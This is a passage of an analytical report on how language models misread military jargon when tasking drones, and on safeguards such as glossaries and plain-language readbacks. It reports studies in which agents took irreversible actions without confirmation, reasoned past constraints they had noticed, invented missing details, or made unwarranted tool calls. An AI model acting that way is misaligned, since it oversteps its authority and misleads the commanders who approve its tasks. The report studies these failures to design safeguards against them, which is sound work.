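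| Wrong reading of what is permitted | The model reads "weapons tight" as a shortage of weapons and leaves an earlier, looser firing rule in force |

After "no effect", the best outcome is that the agent asks a clarifying question, provided someone is there to answer it. *Drift-Bench* (2026) separates missing details from ambiguous wording because they call for different questions. If the end time is missing, the agent should ask for it. If "TF" could mean either of two units, the agent should name both and ask which the sender meant.

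Agents don't always ask about missing details. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites an earlier test in which models tended to invent plausible values for them. In some of the 25 cases examined in *AgentAbstain* (2026), models took irreversible actions without confirmation. In others, they noticed a constraint and then found a reason to go ahead anyway. One model instead asked for information it already had. A commander who gets many such questions may start approving everything.

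An empty search result is usually harder to notice than a stalled task because it can look like a genuine answer. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) queried a commercial service for people of a given job level. The service's own term, "vp", returned 28,417 results, while the equally reasonable "vice_president" returned none, with no error message. A tasking system that searched for friendly troops under a term its database didn't use could also get no results and treat the ground as clear.

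### Robots that act on a misreading

*CoBoVLA* (Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of what follows a misread instruction. It tested a simulated robot arm on ten household tasks, such as opening a drawer, worded in 4,092 different ways. One part of the program turns the words into a short code, and another part moves the arm using only that code. The researchers could therefore check separately whether the program read an instruction correctly and whether the arm moved well.

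The arm succeeded in 91% of runs when the code was right and in 27.2% when it was wrong. Its overall success rate was 81.1%, which implies that the program misread about 16% of the instructions. The arm still succeeded in more than a quarter of the runs with a misreading. The failures include runs in which it achieved nothing and runs in which it did a different job.

Some of the damaging wordings were only slightly odd. One version of the test reworded five tasks, using phrases a second-language speaker could easily produce, such as "open the middle layer of the drawer". The arm's successes on those five tasks fell from 46 out of 50 to 28. SmolVLA, another robot program, fell from 37 to 11.

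Other robot researchers have distinguished between choosing the wrong action and choosing the wrong object. *APT* (2026) reports that a robot program called π0.5 failed all 20 trials in which it had to do several tasks in a row, and the researchers attributed every failure to language. In 12 trials it did the wrong part of the job or switched tasks at the wrong time, and in 8 it went for the wrong target. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026), a robot asked for "the middle bowl" took the one in the middle of its camera image instead of the one in the middle of the row on the table. A drone told to watch "the house on the left" could make the same mistake, because the drone's left may not be the commander's left.

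Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest test to drone tasking in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*. Their software turns each spoken command into one of 13 actions, an addressee and any further details. Many errors came from misheard speech, so the error rates are a poor guide to typed orders, but one confusion was about meaning. The model had trouble telling whether a phrase like "stop what you are doing" meant "abort", which ends the mission and makes the drone return or land, or "suspend", which makes it hover where it is.

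Ameri and colleagues also measured how often the system wrongly carried out critical commands, such as abort or land. Their best setup had a rate of 7.4% with clear audio and 15.3% with background noise, although they aimed for nearly zero. Their design requires an operator to confirm critical commands, which might stop many of these errors. They tested only synthetic voices and did not fly any drones.

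### The same error rate in every slot

If a commander sends 1,000 orders like the Kestrel one and the model misreads each term 2% of the time, it will misread each term about 20 times. The consequences differ greatly from term to term.

| Term | What a misreading could do | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kestrel 2 | Another drone leaves its own job to do this one | Usually, once somebody notices |
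| The Bakery | The drone watches from the wrong ridge | Yes, but the flank goes unwatched in the meantime |
| Screen | Smoke shows the enemy where to look | No |
| TF | The drone watches another unit's flank | Yes, with the same gap |
| Weapons tight | The drone fires at people nobody has identified as hostile | No |
| BINGO | The drone reports too late and runs out of battery | Only if the crew can recover it |

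An overall score such as 98% accuracy would count an error in any of the six rows equally. A supplier could therefore halve the errors on TF and advertise a better average without reducing errors on "weapons tight".

There is especially little evidence about permission, but *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tested a related case. Four small models directed simulated drones and ground robots at a checkpoint, where a standing rule required at least one machine at each gate. When told to "send all assets to the east gate immediately", some models sent several machines there and left other gates uncovered. They interpreted the words of the order correctly but did not apply the rule that limited it. A human subordinate might have asked whether the commander meant to override the rule.

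### Six terms in one order

Small error rates compound across the terms of an order. If a model reads each of six terms correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole order right 88.6% of the time (0.98⁶). At 95% per term, it gets 73.5% of orders right, so about 265 in 1,000 would contain at least one misreading. These accuracy rates are illustrative, and nobody has published real ones for military orders.

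In Ameri and colleagues' results, errors in a command's action and addressee occurred together slightly more often than they would if they were independent. In clear audio, their model got the action right in 91.5% of commands and the addressee right in 75.4%. Independent errors would have left both right in 69.0% of commands, but the model got both right in 70.5%. With noise, it got both right in 62.9%, compared with the 59.6% expected from independent errors. Presumably, one badly heard sentence could spoil both the action and the addressee.

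Misreadings may cluster more in typed orders. Suppose one order in ten comes from a unit with unfamiliar shorthand, and the model misreads 32% of the terms in those orders and 2% in all others. The average is still 5%, but the number of orders with a misreading drops from 265 to 193 per 1,000. About 90 of the 100 orders from that unit contain a misreading, so the system is nearly useless to it.

The words around a term may also correct a misreading before it reaches the tool call, and a reviewer may catch one afterwards. This table changes one assumption at a time from a starting case of 95% accuracy, independent errors and no correction.

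| Assumption changed | Pessimistic value | Wrong orders per 1,000 | Optimistic value | Wrong orders per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on each term | 95% | 265 | 98% | 114 |
| How errors are spread | Independent | 265 | Clustered | 193 |
| Share of misreadings that context corrects | 20% | 217 | 80% | 59 |
| Share of wrong orders that a reviewer stops | 20% | 212 | 80% | 53 |

The number of wrong orders that get through depends most on the reviewer, and almost as much on context. If errors are clustered and context corrects half of the misreadings, 118 of every 1,000 orders are wrong before review. A reviewer who stops 90% of those lets 12 through, and one who stops 10% lets 106 through.

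The calculation assumes that each order gives the reviewer a fresh chance to notice the misreading, which is probably too optimistic. Models make consistent errors, so a reviewer could see the same one every night and get used to it.

### Why a benchmark gap isn't a tasking error rate

If an agent completes ten fewer shopping tasks per hundred in Hindi than in English, it doesn't follow that ten more drones per hundred will go to the wrong place. The rate of wrong tasks depends on at least four quantities:

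wrong tasks = how often orders contain the term × how often the model misreads it × how often the misreading changes the task × how often nobody catches it

A vocabulary test estimates only the second of these. An agent test combines the second with the third, and also counts failures that have nothing to do with words. Agents tend to act less in languages other than English, so some of their extra failures in those languages are probably cases where they stopped acting.

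Arora and colleagues cite a tiny program that scored 95.8% on a standard set of robot tasks by identifying each task by number instead of reading an instruction. Larger programs lost 22 to 52 points when researchers reworded the instructions. A high score on familiar wording may therefore show very little about how well a program reads. Li and colleagues argue that earlier military benchmarks overestimate what models can do in real tactical settings, partly because the benchmarks assume perfect information.

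Small tests can also overstate a model's reliability. Gemma-2B, one of the models Solanki and colleagues tested, succeeded on all ten of their commands. A model that fails one command in five on average would still pass all ten about 11% of the time.

Most benchmarks also ignore how serious an error is, but the military planning test by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues weights each item by importance and deducts points for specific wrong moves. Every brief contained three to five of these wrong moves, about two of them critical. GPT-6 Astra's briefs contained the fewest, but the model ranked fifth in coverage of the required content, so the best model depends on whether a buyer is more worried about wrong moves or missing content.

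Even experts find it hard to grade how severe a wrong move is. The grading model and the panel of planners agreed only weakly on the wrong moves (0.21 to 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Solanki and colleagues scored their missions both strictly and leniently, and a run that left a gate uncovered would fail the strict score but could still pass the lenient one.

Misreading rare terms, like the overshadowed medical acronyms, barely lowers an average score. If 10 of the 1,000 military terms in a test are the same newly added brevity word, a model that misreads it every time and makes no other errors scores 99%.

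Human review has the opposite effect, because benchmarks normally leave it out and so count errors that a watch officer would have stopped. It is therefore hard to tell whether a benchmark gap overstates or understates the gap in operations.

### Why fluent errors get past a reviewer

Reviewers tend to notice things that look broken, but a misread term usually produces a task that looks fine. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested this with software agents. The agents treated a tool's output as a problem in 91.3% of trials when it was an explicit error and in 58.8% when it was a plausible but wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing had gone wrong, so some of the 58.8% may have been false alarms.

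People may do better or worse than those agents, but they face the same difficulty. If the model can't find the Bakery and shows an error, the reviewer has to deal with it. If it fills in coordinates for another building, the reviewer sees a valid position, the right drone and the right end time, and won't notice the mistake unless he remembers where the Bakery is or checks the map.

Vague wording can hide an error too. In one of Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' scenarios, the documents named seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5 wrote "willing regional partners", which reads well but isn't specific enough for a staff officer to plan from.

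A reviewer may also not know the term. *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters* cites a 2011 Australian study in which hospital staff correctly interpreted only 43% of common abbreviations in surgical admission notes. A commander who reviews his own order knows what he meant, but if the approval page repeats his words without the model's interpretation, he will read his own meaning into "screen" and approve a smoke screen he didn't intend.

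*FailBench* (2026) tested models that watch recordings of robots and judge whether each task succeeded. On the researchers' informal inspection, the models mostly noticed when a robot handled the wrong object but mostly missed when it released an object in the wrong place. If human reviewers are similar, they would notice that a plan uses the wrong drone more often than that it sends a drone to the wrong ridge. A checker also has to understand the instruction correctly. Solanki and colleagues used the same model to plan a mission and to check it, so it could well repeat its own misreading.

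### What hospitals have counted

Medical researchers have traced some patient harm to misread abbreviations. US health facilities reported 643,151 medication errors to a national programme between 2004 and 2006, and abbreviations caused 4.7% of them, according to the trade article *Abbreviations formally linked to medication errors*. Only 0.3% of the abbreviation errors harmed a patient. Luigi Brunetti, who led the study, thought the figures might understate the problem.

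The most common abbreviation in his team's data was "QD", for once daily, at 43% of the reports they could classify. "U", for units, made up only 13% but accounted for 30 of the 54 harmful cases. A reader can take the U for a zero and turn 10 units into 100. In another case, a doctor ordered an antiviral drug "with HD", meaning haemodialysis, and somebody read it as "TID", three times a day. The patient received three doses a day for two days, became delirious and died.

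Dose errors stand out in other data as well. *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* covers prescribing errors of all causes in children's care. About 9 or 10 in every 1,000 errors did actual harm, and dose errors were linked to the harm in 15 of the 21 patients affected. The rate of harm was about 1.5 per 1,000 orders. No army has published an equivalent rate for machine tasking.

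Harm also depends on how late the error occurs. *Analysis of Medication Errors Reported by Community Pharmacists* covers 9,046 errors in South Korea, 88.3% of which pharmacists or patients caught before anyone took the medicine. Prescribing accounted for 89.5% of all the errors but only 10% of the harmful ones, while dispensing, where the pharmacist hands over the medicine, accounted for 6.7% of the errors and 73.3% of the harmful ones. *Medication‐related incidents at 19 hospitals* similarly found that 58.8% of prescribing errors never reached the patient, whereas most errors in giving the medicine did, though few caused harm.

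The comparison with tasking has several limits. A pharmacist, who is a trained second reader, checks most prescriptions before they reach the patient, and a drone may have no equivalent check. These records count human misreadings, which vary from person to person, while a model can repeat one misreading across every drone it controls. Most of the counts also rely on people reporting errors, so they miss those that nobody noticed. A patient can often tolerate one wrong dose, but a strike can't be undone. The 0.3% therefore can't be used to estimate how often a misread order would do harm.

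### Staff work or urgent orders?

One argument that misreadings will do little damage is that armed forces use text models mostly for staff work, which officers can reread before acting. Another is that hospital errors were mostly harmless. On this view, a misread acronym in a draft wastes a few minutes.

The opposing view is that the worst errors will mostly occur in short, urgent orders. A short order gives the model little context to correct a misreading. For example, "Kestrel 2, abort" contains nothing to help a model that confuses abort with suspend. The person approving an urgent order also has little time to check it. The assumptions about context and checking time affected the calculation most.

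Mistakes in staff work can also do harm. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested models on mission analysis because every later step of a plan builds on its results. On the step that lists known facts, models made the flagged mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact, in 44% of the cases where they could have. Days later, an error like that could end up in an order to a drone, even if the order itself is perfectly worded.

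The second view seems stronger on harm, even if the first is right about frequency. Suppose that of every 1,000 misreadings, 950 occur in staff work and 50 in urgent orders. Suppose also that one in 10,000 of the staff-work misreadings hurts somebody, compared with one in 100 of those in urgent orders. At these invented rates, misreadings in urgent orders would cause about 84% of the harm.

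## Which safeguards reduce these errors?

The most useful safeguard is probably a current glossary that software checks for every order, because strong models nearly always follow a definition they are given. Terms missing from the glossary need a second safeguard, and the best candidate is a readback in plain words. Extra training helps small models much more than large ones.

| Safeguard | Military language it helps with | How it usually fails |
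|---|---|---|
| Glossary | All four kinds, if someone has entered the term | An outdated or foreign entry supplies the wrong meaning |
| Further training | Published acronyms, brevity words and doctrinal terms | It can't teach unit shorthand, and published lists change |
| Translating into English first | None directly, only the words around the terms | A term changes meaning on the way |
| Restricted order language | Doctrinal terms, call signs and place names | The order-giver can't express what the form leaves out |
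| Plain-language orders | Acronyms and brevity words | Everyday words can also have two meanings |
| Readback in plain words | All four kinds | The sender doesn't notice the mistake |
| Clarifying questions | Acronyms and unit shorthand | The model doesn't know that it has misread anything |

### Finding the words to look up

Before software can supply definitions, it has to work out which words need them, and it can do this by asking the model. In *Enhancing Retrieval Augmentation via Adversarial Collaboration* (2025), a system for medical questions first asks the model to answer yes or no to whether the question contains medical terms it doesn't understand. Another prompt has the model list the terms that need explaining, and the software then gives the model background text to summarise.

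Asking a model to report terms it doesn't understand should work for LRB, the battalion's abbreviation for the last red barn, since the letters have no everyday meaning. It works poorly for "screen", because a model that takes the word to mean a smoke screen has no reason to report it. The general model in the study of medical jargon made this kind of error, missing everyday words that have a special clinical sense.

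Another way is to check every word in the order against the glossary, regardless of how the model interprets it. For the railway contest, Hribach and colleagues built a dictionary from public railway glossaries, SNCF's open technical documents and the expansions in the training items. For each acronym, the software retrieved the possible expansions with definitions and examples of use. A military version could find TF, BINGO, "screen" and "weapons tight" in the Kestrel order, and also the Bakery if the battalion had added that name to the glossary. Simple rules could split a string such as "LRB/CP" at the slash and look up both halves.

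Matching every word also produces false matches. For example, "The screen in the command post is broken" would trigger the doctrinal entry for "screen." This does little harm if the software presents the entry as one possible meaning and lets the model choose.

The dictionary lookup should run on the sender's exact words. *Telco-oRAG* (2025), a system for questions about telecoms standards, has a language model rephrase the question first. It then finds the abbreviations and technical terms in the rephrased version and adds their definitions before searching the standards. This suits a question such as what PCRF (a network function) does, because the rephrasing will probably keep the abbreviation. But a model that rephrased "Report BINGO" as "Report success" would remove the code word before the dictionary could match it.

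If the glossary is short, the software can put the whole list in the model's context with every order, so detection is unnecessary. A battalion's place names and call signs would fit easily. The full brevity list takes more room, which may be limited on an offline control station.

Models need to look up unfamiliar abbreviations as well as notice them. *X-SYNTH* (2026) describes a seller who received an email headed "Create FZ for PO" with a contract attached. Claude Opus 4.6 interpreted the rest of the situation correctly and flagged both abbreviations as unknown, listing a document, a system or a step in a process as possible meanings of FZ. It then reported that there was nothing to file. The same response in a tasking system would stall the task.

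The X-SYNTH software worked out from 47 of a seller's earlier interactions that FZ meant "Formal Zone", the company's term for filing a new business opportunity. A battalion's message log could similarly suggest that "the Bakery" is a particular ridge if soldiers send drones there whenever they mention it, even if nobody has recorded what the name means. The X-SYNTH example comes from the system's own developers. Meanings inferred from logs can also be wrong, so a person should approve each one before it enters the glossary.

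### Old entries and conflicting glossaries

A wrong entry can do more harm than a missing one. If the battalion moves and its soldiers call a different building the Bakery, the old entry still supplies valid coordinates, but for the old building. A strong model would presumably use them as readily as current ones, whereas without an entry it might ask which building was meant.

Published lists go out of date too. A control station that still had the previous edition of the American brevity list would give the model some outdated definitions. Call signs change far more often. If each entry had an expiry date, the software could reject old entries and request replacements from the unit. If each entry also included the name of the person who entered it, the crew would know whom to ask.

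In a coalition, two current glossaries can define the same term differently. Many systems search by meaning, which makes this worse. They turn each passage into a list of numbers and return the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. The American and NATO definitions of BINGO would have almost identical numbers, so such a search could hardly distinguish them.

Agrawal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Enterprise RAG for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe this failure in company software. They extracted business rules from 241 code repositories belonging to 18 services. A search could return a rule from the wrong service that had the same structure as the right one, with a high similarity score and no sign of an error. Their remedy is to identify which documents apply first and search only those, so that the wrong service's rule can't appear in the results.

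A coalition system could do the same by identifying the sender's army before looking up a term. When the Estonian commander types CHATTER, the software would search only the NATO list, so it would not retrieve the American CHATTERMARK. It could also filter by type of operation to determine whether BLACKOUT concerns an aircraft's lights or a ship's radar.

Filtering definitions by the sender's nationality can fail. A Danish officer who has spent a year in an American headquarters may use either army's meaning of BINGO. When two lists define a term differently and the sender could be using either, the software has to ask which one is meant.

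### What further training adds

Training a model on military documents teaches it the published meanings of terms, so it does not have to look them up. SALUTE's gains suggest that this works, but the model would need further training for every new edition of the brevity list.

Training can also improve how a model uses tools in a language other than English. Emanuilov tested this in Bulgarian (*Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools*, 2025). He trained three sizes of BgGPT, a family of models that already handled Bulgarian well, on 10,035 conversations about when and how to call a tool. The users and the assistant wrote in Bulgarian, but most of the tool descriptions were in English, as they would be if an Estonian crew used American software.

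The test had 120 cases. The scores are averages over several runs.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | After training | Gain in percentage points | Gain in cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 billion | 50.00% | 78.75% | 28.75 | 34 or 35 |
| 9 billion | 78.33% | 86.67% | 8.34 | 10 |
| 27 billion | 86.67% | 87.50% | 0.83 | 1 |

A gain of one case in 120 could easily be luck, so the study gives no real evidence that the training helped the largest model.

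The smallest model's starting score of 50% overstates its ability. Half of the cases required a tool call, and half required the model to hold back because no tool was suitable or the user had left out necessary details. The untrained model never called a tool, so it failed all 60 cases in the first half and passed all 60 in the second. A drone system using it would never have sent out a drone. After training, the model got 80% right when it had to pick among several tools, but only 55% when more than one tool could plausibly fit.

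The middle model had the opposite fault. It correctly handled only 6 of the 20 cases where a user left out a required detail, and it made 14 tool calls in the whole test that it shouldn't have made. That matches the 14 cases it failed, so it probably went ahead each time without the missing detail. After training, it handled all 20 correctly, but its overall score rose by only 10 cases, so it must have done slightly worse on the rest of the test. For tasking, that could still be a good trade, since the model would ask for a missing end time instead of making one up.

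After training, the most common error was calling the right tool with the wrong details. The marking also ignored differences between Cyrillic spellings of names and their Latin transliterations, even though such a difference could make a map search for a Bulgarian village fail.

The trained 2.6-billion-parameter model did about as well as the untrained 9-billion one, so training could substitute for better hardware in a small offline system. At 4 bits per parameter, the smallest model's parameters take up about 1.3 gigabytes and the largest's about 13.5. A drone team whose tablet can run only the smallest model should expect a large benefit from training but still plan for roughly one failure in five. A team that can run the largest would do better to work on its glossary than on training.

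Training will probably help less in the field than it did in this study. Emanuilov built both the training conversations and the test, and didn't compare the models with others or with the same models working in English, so we can't tell how much of their original weakness came from Bulgarian rather than from lack of practice with tools. None of the cases involved military terms.

### Should the system translate the order into English first?

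Developers often have a system translate a request into English and work from the translation. The argument for this is that models know English best, and the tool descriptions and brevity lists are already in English. But the extra translation can change a term's meaning. For example, an Estonian word for "screen" may come out as "cover".

Many models translate into English whether or not anyone asks them to. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) gave eight models the same tasks in 41 languages and recorded which steps each model chose. Translation was the most common step on all five of the public tests they adapted, and the models wrote their reasoning almost entirely in Latin letters, even when the task was in Hindi script. When told not to go through English, the models followed the instruction less than 1% of the time.

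Mukherjee and colleagues measured how far a model's steps stayed the same when the language changed:

retention = agreement between runs in two languages / agreement between two runs in the same language

Dividing the cross-language figure by the same-language figure matters because a model may not take the same steps twice even in English. With randomness switched off, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.64 across languages and 0.90 within the same language, so it kept about 71% of its usual consistency. The other three models in that comparison kept 71% to 73%.

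Those percentages make the models look better than they are, because unrelated runs agree more than half the time by chance. Correcting for chance cuts the figures to about a fifth. The tools were also only names, and calling one did nothing. So the study tests the steps a model plans, and it doesn't show how many more orders would go wrong.

When the researchers removed the translation tool, the models' steps in different languages became less alike, especially for the models that had used it most. Requiring translation brought the steps closer together. Translating first may therefore make a system behave more predictably across languages, but it could also make the system wrong in a consistent way. Testing an army's Estonian system with English orders would miss every mistake in the translation step, because English orders skip that step.

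Models tend to go through English anyway, so the practical choice may be whether people can see the translation. One of the prompts in *No One Fits All* (2026) makes the model write out its English translation of a question before reasoning about it. In that paper, translating first is one of several strategies, and a system learns which to use for a given question. For orders, a written translation would let a bilingual soldier notice that "screen" had become "cover".

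A fair test of working through English has to count every translation step. *Translating the Translator* (2026) compares two routes that start from the same facts, extracted from a passage in its original language. On one route, the model answers directly. On the other, software translates the facts into English, answers in English and translates the answer back. A drone needs only the English tool call, so the last translation matters only for the readback to the commander.

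The customer-service test in South-East Asian languages suggested that a strong model can often act on the original text without a translation. An Estonian order that keeps BINGO and TF in English may be best left untranslated.

Tests of these methods can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to language. Mukherjee and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, seemed to fail badly in the multilingual tests because the scoring program couldn't parse its answers. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised its measured accuracy 26-fold, but its accuracy on the answers the program could read hardly changed.

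### Orders in a restricted language

Another approach is to stop writing orders as free text. Militaries already standardise English to reduce misunderstanding. Freestone (2026) argues in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army, that some of these measures could also make language models safer. He points out that people designed programming languages to instruct computers, while everyday language evolved among people who sometimes cooperated and sometimes deceived each other.

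Armies have tried to write orders that a computer can process without interpreting English. The Coalition Battle Management Language (C-BML), a 2014 standard, builds an order from who, what, when, where and why. Related work on a formal grammar gave each kind of task a fixed set of details. C2SIM, a 2020 standard for connecting command systems with simulations, replaced C-BML.

C2SIM defines the things an order can mention and how they relate. *C2SIM Specification*, a short guide from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes a general core, a layer of common military concepts and an extension for land operations. Each country keeps its own command system, and the systems exchange messages in XML, which labels every piece of information. Software can reject a message that doesn't fit the definitions.

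This is roughly how the Kestrel order would divide up. The contents are illustrative, and a real message would hold codes and coordinates.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who gives the order? | The battalion headquarters |
| Who carries it out? | The drone known today as Kestrel 2 |
| What? | Screen, chosen from a list of defined tasks |
| Where? | Coordinates for the ruined house and a line for the north flank |
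| When? | Until 05:30 on a stated date, in a stated time zone |
| Why? | To give the task force early warning |

Each army's software could display the task "screen" in its own language while storing the same code. An Estonian officer would pick the Estonian label, and no machine would have to translate the task during the operation. The armies would still have to agree beforehand on which Estonian term matches the code. The "why" field, which gives the task's purpose, also helps, because a reviewer who saw "lay smoke" beside "to give early warning" would probably notice that the task didn't fit the purpose.

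A restricted language can't express everything an officer can say in an ordinary sentence. "Weapons tight" and "Report BINGO" don't fit neatly under any of the five questions, so the format needs extra fields for them. It has no entry for a hunch, such as "keep an eye on the red barn, something's off there", and it can express degrees of urgency or doubt only if somebody has defined them.

Another loss is the brevity that trust between people allows. Many armies let a commander state a task in one term and leave the subordinate to decide how to do it. If a machine can't plan for itself, the commander, a staff officer or another program has to break the task into steps it can execute.

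The form protects against misreading only when the officer giving the order fills it in. If a language model fills it in from the officer's typed sentence, most of the benefit is lost, because the model can still read "screen" as smoke and choose a valid code for smoke. However, an officer with cold hands may prefer to type a sentence.

Freestone doesn't think such measures go far enough for dangerous work. He recommends against using language models for tasks that involve high levels of trust or autonomous decisions, even if they become as reliable as communication between people. He accepts the models for low-stakes tasks, in which he includes translation, summarising and answering queries. Translation seems out of place in that list, since the mistranslated Arabic word for a launcher's grip nearly put people on a target list.

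### Why the US government advised police to drop ten-codes

American police had conflicting code lists long before language models existed. In 1937 a police communications association began developing ten-codes, numbered codes such as 10-4 for "message received", because radio channels were scarce. Successive official lists defined 10-32 in turn as a request for a drunkometer (an early breath test), an announcement of a chase and a warning about a man with a gun. Local agencies also had their own versions. New Zealand's police still use 10-4 to mean "repeat your last message" and 10-7 to mean that a unit has arrived, whereas 10-7 means "out of service" on the American list.

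Each agency's version of the ten-codes works internally but causes trouble when agencies have to cooperate, as they did in the rescue operations after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. That autumn the Federal Emergency Management Agency discouraged ten-codes because their meanings varied so widely. In 2006 the federal government recommended that agencies use everyday language instead. The national system for managing emergencies forbids the codes. By the end of 2009, 19 states had switched to plain English, but many departments still used ten-codes in 2011.

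A coalition is more like the agencies that responded to Katrina than a single police force, so the same reasoning favours plain language. Fighter pilots have a good reason to keep BINGO, since they may have only a second to speak. Someone typing an order to a drone loses little by writing "tell me when the battery is down to 30%", which also gives the model a number it would otherwise have to find.

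Plain language can be misread too, so the sender still has to check that the model understood. Around 1979 the police association offered phrases to replace the numbers, and some of them had narrow definitions. "In service" meant that a unit was working but not necessarily available, while "available" meant that it could take an assignment. A model could easily send a new job to a unit that was only "in service". Second-language writers can also still use false friends such as "control", which the Danish officer used when he meant "check".

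### Reading the task back in plain words

Soldiers already check orders by readback, in which the receiver repeats the order and the sender corrects any mistake. This works partly because both people have learned the same terms. With a model, repeating the jargon shows only that it received the right text, not that it interpreted the terms correctly.

If the model misreads several terms in the armed version of the Kestrel order, the sender sees very different things depending on how the model reads the order back.

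| Order | Readback in jargon | Readback in plain words |
|---|---|---|
| From the Bakery | "From the Bakery" | Coordinates, with the point marked on a map |
| Screen the TF's north flank | "Screening TF's north flank" | "Lay smoke along the north side of the task force" |
| Weapons tight | "Weapons tight" | "Ammunition is short. The firing rule stays the same" |
| Report BINGO | "Will report BINGO" | "Send a message when the drone finds something" |

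The middle column looks perfect. In the right-hand column, the first line would alarm anyone who knows where the ruined house stands, and every other line would alarm the commander at once.

The plain-language readback has to come from the tool call. If the model writes it from the order, the readback may describe the right task while the tool call contains the wrong one. Conventional software can avoid this by filling a fixed sentence from the fields the drone will receive, so that an action code for smoke always produces the words "lay smoke". Asking the model to explain its tool call would be less reliable.

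A sender who writes second-language English would probably notice the gross errors in the table. He may also notice errors in his own English that he had missed. If "Control the bridge" comes back as "take and hold the bridge", the Danish officer will see that the system didn't understand he meant "check". If "must not wait" comes back as "is forbidden to wait", the German officer will probably recognize his mistake. Digits and maps help speakers of any language. An officer who typed "half six" and meant 5:30 can spot the error when the system shows "06:30".

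Finer differences are easier to miss. An officer with level 2 reading might not notice that "watch and delay the enemy" commits the drone to more than "watch and warn". He may also assume that the fluent English on the screen is right and his own is wrong, especially if he is junior or in a hurry.

Reading the task back in the sender's own language would catch some of these errors, but machine translation can hide the mistake again. Suppose the system translated the Estonian commander's word for "screen" as "cover". It may then translate "cover" back into the same Estonian word he typed, and he would approve the task without seeing the error. The system can avoid this by reading back sentences that a person has translated in advance, one for each action the drone can perform.

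Readbacks also take time, and people who approve many correct ones may stop reading them. A system could reserve the full check for fields where a mistake can't be undone, such as firing rules and the choice of action.

### Do models ask when they should?

Clarifying questions would take less of the commander's attention than readbacks if the model asked only when it needed to. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports how often three models asked questions when a task lacked necessary information. Each model ran 100 sessions of office work in a simulated software company and had a tool for asking the user questions.

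| Model | Sessions with at least one question | When the first question came, on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | Never |

The timing of the questions is nearly as worrying as the totals. An office agent that asks for clarification halfway through a task may have wasted some effort, but a drone will already have flown somewhere, possibly to the wrong place. Stronger models have come out since and may ask more often.

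A high rate of asking for clarification doesn't prove good judgement, because a model that asked about everything would score 100%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore mixes incomplete tasks with complete ones and checks whether the agent can tell them apart. It makes tasks incomplete by deleting details such as "black" or "leather" from shopping instructions, or by shortening a household task to "put a mug somewhere".

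*LHAW* (2026) also measures how much worse agents do when information is missing, how much of the loss they recover by asking questions, and the gain per question. It varies how burdensome the agent believes a question to be. A designer of military software would face a similar choice about what to tell the agent, since one told that the commander is busy may ask too few questions and one told to be careful may ask too many.

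Two systems can behave differently even when they use the same model. *AM-Bench* (2026) contains six faulty versions of each of 48 tasks, in which the goal, the context or a limit is ambiguous or missing. It tests them with different models and different software for assembling the model's context and managing its tool calls. The same change to that software could raise one model's success rate and lower another's. A supplier's figures for a model alone are therefore weak evidence of how often the finished system will ask for clarification.

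All of these tests remove or blur information that the agent needs, much like an order that has no end time or names a Bakery that isn't on the list. They don't test orders containing terms like "screen" or "weapons tight", which look complete even when the model misreads the term, so it has no reason to ask what the term means.

Some requests for clarification shouldn't depend on the model's judgement. If a place name has no entry, if an entry has expired, or if two allied lists give different meanings for BINGO and the sender could be using either, ordinary software can pause the task and ask for clarification. This rule will always catch a place name such as "the last red barn" if nobody has entered it. It won't catch an everyday word that one army uses in its own way and that no glossary lists, such as the Danish officer's "control".
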